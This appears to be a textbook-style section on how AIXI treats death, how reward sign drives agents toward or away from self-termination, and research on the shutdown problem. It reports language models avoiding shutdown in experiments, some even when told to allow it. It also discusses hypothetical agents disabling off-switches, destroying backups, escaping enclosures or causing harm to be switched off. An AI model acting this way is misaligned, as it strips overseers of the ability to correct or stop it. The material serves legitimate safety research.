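The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than one, because some programs on its list produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. As Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no algorithm can separate these programs from the rest, so AIXI has to keep them all. If programs with 3% of the weight produce nothing on the next step, the probabilities of all possible observations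 add up to only 97%. Predictions that may fall short in this way form a *semimeasure*.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 3% as the probability that the agent dies on that step. In this theory, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, and it can't act again unless it receives a new observation.

Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the absorbing state of earlier sections, which earns a reward of zero for ever (Theorem 5). For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment that assigns the missing part to a special "death" observation, which then repeats for ever with a reward of zero. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its discount and its probability. The second environment adds only terms with a reward of zero to this sum, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

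AIXI therefore follows the zero-value convention, although its definition contains no death state and no reward for dying.

### The same cliff with two reward scales

Martin and colleagues first consider AIμ, an agent that knows its environment exactly. They prove two results about actions that lead to certain, immediate death.

If no reward is negative, AIμ avoids such an action (Theorem 7):

1. The fatal action has a value of 0, because the probability of any further reward is 0.
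2. At least one other action has a value different from 0. Martin and colleagues assume this, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to decide.
3. No reward is negative, so that other value must be positive, and the other action is better.

If every reward is negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever it has one (Theorem 8). A fatal action has value 0. Any other action leaves some chance of at least one more negative reward, so its value is below 0.

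Suppose AIμ stands on a cliff. Staying there earns 0.6 points per step for ever, and jumping is fatal. Rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A designer then subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0 and staying earns −0.4 per step. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Rewards | Stay | Jump | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 60 | 0 | Stay |
| Between −1 and 0 | −40 | 0 | Jump |
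| Between −1 and 0, with the reward after death also lowered by 1 | −40 | −100 | Stay |

This doesn't contradict the rule for endless tasks. The shift is harmless if it also applies after the end, as in the last row for the ledge game. But a semimeasure contains no reward for death that the designer could lower, so the value of death stays at zero while all other values shift.

Martin and colleagues call the change in behaviour surprising and attribute it to the use of semimeasures. Kobayashi's pendulum experiment is a counterpart in an ordinary task. The theorems also imply that more skill or knowledge wouldn't help, because an agent with perfect knowledge also jumps.

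They cover only some cases, though. If rewards can be exactly 0, an action that earns 0 for ever has the same value as death. If some rewards are positive and others negative, AIμ compares the value of carrying on with zero, so whether it prefers death can depend on the state.

The theorems also don't cover actions that are merely risky. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action earns 1 point per step. A risky one earns 2 points, but half the time the agent dies before receiving them. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If a designer subtracts 0.6 from both rewards, playing safe is worth 0.4 and taking the risk is worth 1.4/3, or about 0.47. AIμ would now choose the risky action and die after two steps on average, although both rewards are still positive. The subtraction lowers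 the value of the safe policy more because an agent that plays safe survives to collect more rewards.

### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability should count as death, and write that they know of no strong argument linking it to a real chance of dying. The probability is missing because some programs stop making predictions, which may only mean that those programs model the environment poorly.

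They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead of death. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability over possible futures and evaluates each policy by the worst of them. On the cliff, the worst future after a jump earns 0 per step on the first reward scale and −1 per step on the second. Jumping is worth 0 and −100 respectively, so the agent stays in both cases. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the ignorance rule gives the same values as death, so Theorem 7 still holds. When rewards are negative, the incentive to jump disappears because the worst possible reward shifts along with the other rewards.

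The ignorance rule can also make an agent take more risks. In the example with the risky action, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent counts at least 1 point for every step after its predictions run out. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

Neither interpretation follows from the mathematics alone. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the shortfall as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. AIXI's theorists have long used a third option, which is to scale up the remaining predictions so that they sum to one. An agent that did this would never predict its own death.

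### An agent that never observes its own death

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. AIXI's estimate of the risk of death tends to zero if the environment is safe (Theorem 9), but this can also happen in a dangerous environment.

Suppose an agent considers two possibilities equally likely. In one, it has a 10% chance of dying on every step. In the other, its observations are the same but it can't die. The first possibility is the true one. Each time the agent survives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9:

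| Steps survived | Probability it assigns to the dangerous environment | Its estimate of the risk on the next step | Actual chance of surviving this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The actual risk is 10% throughout. The only event that could raise the agent's estimate of that risk is its own death, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds the agent gives the true, dangerous environment over its safe version never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives a real risk (Theorem 10). They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the next step tends to zero along the sequence of actions it takes (Theorem 11). This result describes agents that survive, and at a constant risk of 10% per step, only about one in 38,000 would survive 100 steps.

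AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal. Suppose that on the cliff, with rewards between 0 and 1, it suspects from the start that jumping is fatal and always stays. Staying carries no risk, so its survival is not evidence about the jump. If AIXI began with even odds that a jump would kill it, the odds are still even after a million steps. Because it doesn't jump, it becomes confident that it will go on living, but it would have to jump and survive to become confident that jumping isn't fatal.

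Unlike AIXI, most of the agents in earlier sections die in thousands of training episodes and start again, so they learn about death from their own deaths. Even the Adventure Seeker agents, which came to treat the edge of the hill as safe, had seen many falls and forgotten them. A trained agent is closer to AIXI's position when it faces a danger that never occurred in training.

### The shutdown problem

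Martin and colleagues suggest that their results bear on the *shutdown problem*, the question of how to build a capable agent that will let people switch it off. An agent can pursue most goals better while it is running, so it may have a reason to disable its off-switch. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its job until someone presses the button, and then stop. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor make them press it.

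They prove that valuing shutdown too little gives the agent a reason to prevent a press, and valuing it too much gives it a reason to cause one. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if nobody presses the button and s points if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50%. It can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either costs 0.1 points, which it loses only if the button stays unpressed. The expected scores are:

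- leave the button alone: 5 + 0.5s
- make a press less likely: 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1s = 8.91 + 0.1s
- make a press more likely: 0.1 × 9.9 + 0.9s = 0.99 + 0.9s

The agent leaves the button alone only if s is between about 9.78 and 10.03. As the penalty for interfering shrinks, this range narrows until only s = 10 is left.

AIXI makes the same comparison between dying and carrying on, except that the value of death is fixed at 0 and the value of carrying on depends on the reward scale. In the cliff example, AIμ would resist shutdown if staying were worth 60, seek it if staying were worth −40, and be indifferent only if staying were worth exactly 0.

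Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* extends the argument to agents that needn't assign a number to every outcome. Under six conditions on its choices, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. A useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts for the same length of life. If it can rank every pair of options consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

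Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such models omit the information in a request to shut down. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on will do harm, so an agent that cares somewhat about human welfare may prefer to stop, even if it would otherwise have preferred to carry on. The danger remains only if the agent is badly mistaken about human interests or largely indifferent to them, and Thorstad argues that this assumption needs separate support.

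The experiments Thorstad discusses are consistent with both views. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow it, o3 still avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 did so in 72%. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by telling the models to allow the shutdown and explaining how. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. None of the models was doing anything harmful, so the tests don't show whether a model would, as Thorstad expects, respond to the warning in a shutdown request.

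### Designing an agent to end itself

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using the sign of the rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to specify a forbidden action, a specification that a clever system might find a way around. But they warn that an agent trying to destroy itself is dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so is a major design problem.

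An agent that could shut itself down at once would do no work. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal but putting obstacles in its way. Designers who fear hacking could lock the off-button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and those who fear internet access could put the shutdown procedure on a website. An agent without these abilities can earn its shutdown by completing tasks, while one that acquires them will use them to shut itself down.

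Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages in making shutdown the goal. It is easier to define than human flourishing, for example as computer use below some threshold. An agent also can't keep pursuing it after shutting down, whereas an agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may use ever more resources to check. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an agent could still take drastic precautions before trying to shut down.

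The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that can't reach its own off-button may deliberately do harm so that people press it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could change the agent's surroundings after such a failure and try again. In their example, an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself switched off. If the next version does the same, the designers might shut it down only slowly, leaving it too little computing power to cause more trouble. This reply is reasonable for disturbing images, but much weaker if the quickest way to be switched off is to cause a disaster, because the designers would discover their mistake only when the disaster happened.

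If people switch off the agent that loses 0.4 points per step and restart it 100 steps later, being switched off is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (−40), or about −15. This is better than carrying on (−40) but worse than a permanent end (0), so the agent has a reason to destroy its backups or prevent people from restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson also consider the reverse case, in which an agent that seeks only a temporary shutdown may set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off.

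Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the obstacles into two enclosures, one inside the other. The off-button lies between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would be enough to escape from it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. The system's first goal is to shut down, and its second is to do useful work. Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions hold:

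1. For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is already enough to reach the button.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
3. That system presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, so the argument depends on whether they hold. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that no engineer can guarantee the fourth assumption. Conitzer shares this worry, since developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure until the system goes back to work. A system could also work for years, become indispensable, and then reach the button. Conitzer therefore recommends escape puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

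### Why the sign is a weaker guide for trained agents

Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently from theirs. One difference is that AIμ assumes it will play perfectly from now on, so in the place of the wolf that ran into the boulder, it would have hunted.

AIXI also differs from a trained network in that it receives and maximises rewards for as long as it exists. A trained network may receive none after training, when it applies what it has learned. Negative rewards taught Kobayashi's agents to move a cart so that two poles fell over, but nothing in that training would lead the same network to look for an off-switch in another task.

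Goldstein and Robinson recognise a similar risk. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may learn to value the pressing itself, then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. They suggest systematically negative rewards as a possible remedy, citing Martin and colleagues. But negative rewards shape only what the agent learns in training, and it may still learn something other than a general tendency to shut down.

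*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), by contrast, describes how a shutdown goal could keep an agent running. The agent confuses the value of getting closer to its goal with a reward for doing so. If the goal is shutdown, the agent may earn such a reward for each step towards it but avoid the last step so that it can keep collecting. The imitation agents that circled in front of the goal kept collecting positive rewards in the same way.

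A trained agent may not even value its shutdown at zero. Thorstad describes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about agents in situations they never met in training, where the shutdown state and every other state can have any learned reward. For any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to means shutdown is no longer the best choice, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. Krakovna and Kramár treat all rewards that fit the training as equally likely, and conclude that agents will probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad rejects this assumption because trained networks apply what they learned to new situations. If they do, what an agent learned about shutdown in training matters more than the sign of its rewards.

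Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks shutdown-seeking agents are unlikely to be very useful and proposes training agents that have no preference between lives of different lengths. Such an agent still prefers a better life to a worse one of the same length. In training, it gets a lower reward if it keeps choosing the same length, so it learns to vary its choice. The method has worked on simple agents in grid worlds.

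Thorstad points out that an agent can earn less if it ignores the value of a longer game when it chooses how long to play. Suppose a game lasts two steps and offers one coin, but the agent can extend it to five steps and collect 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss grows with the value of the longer game.
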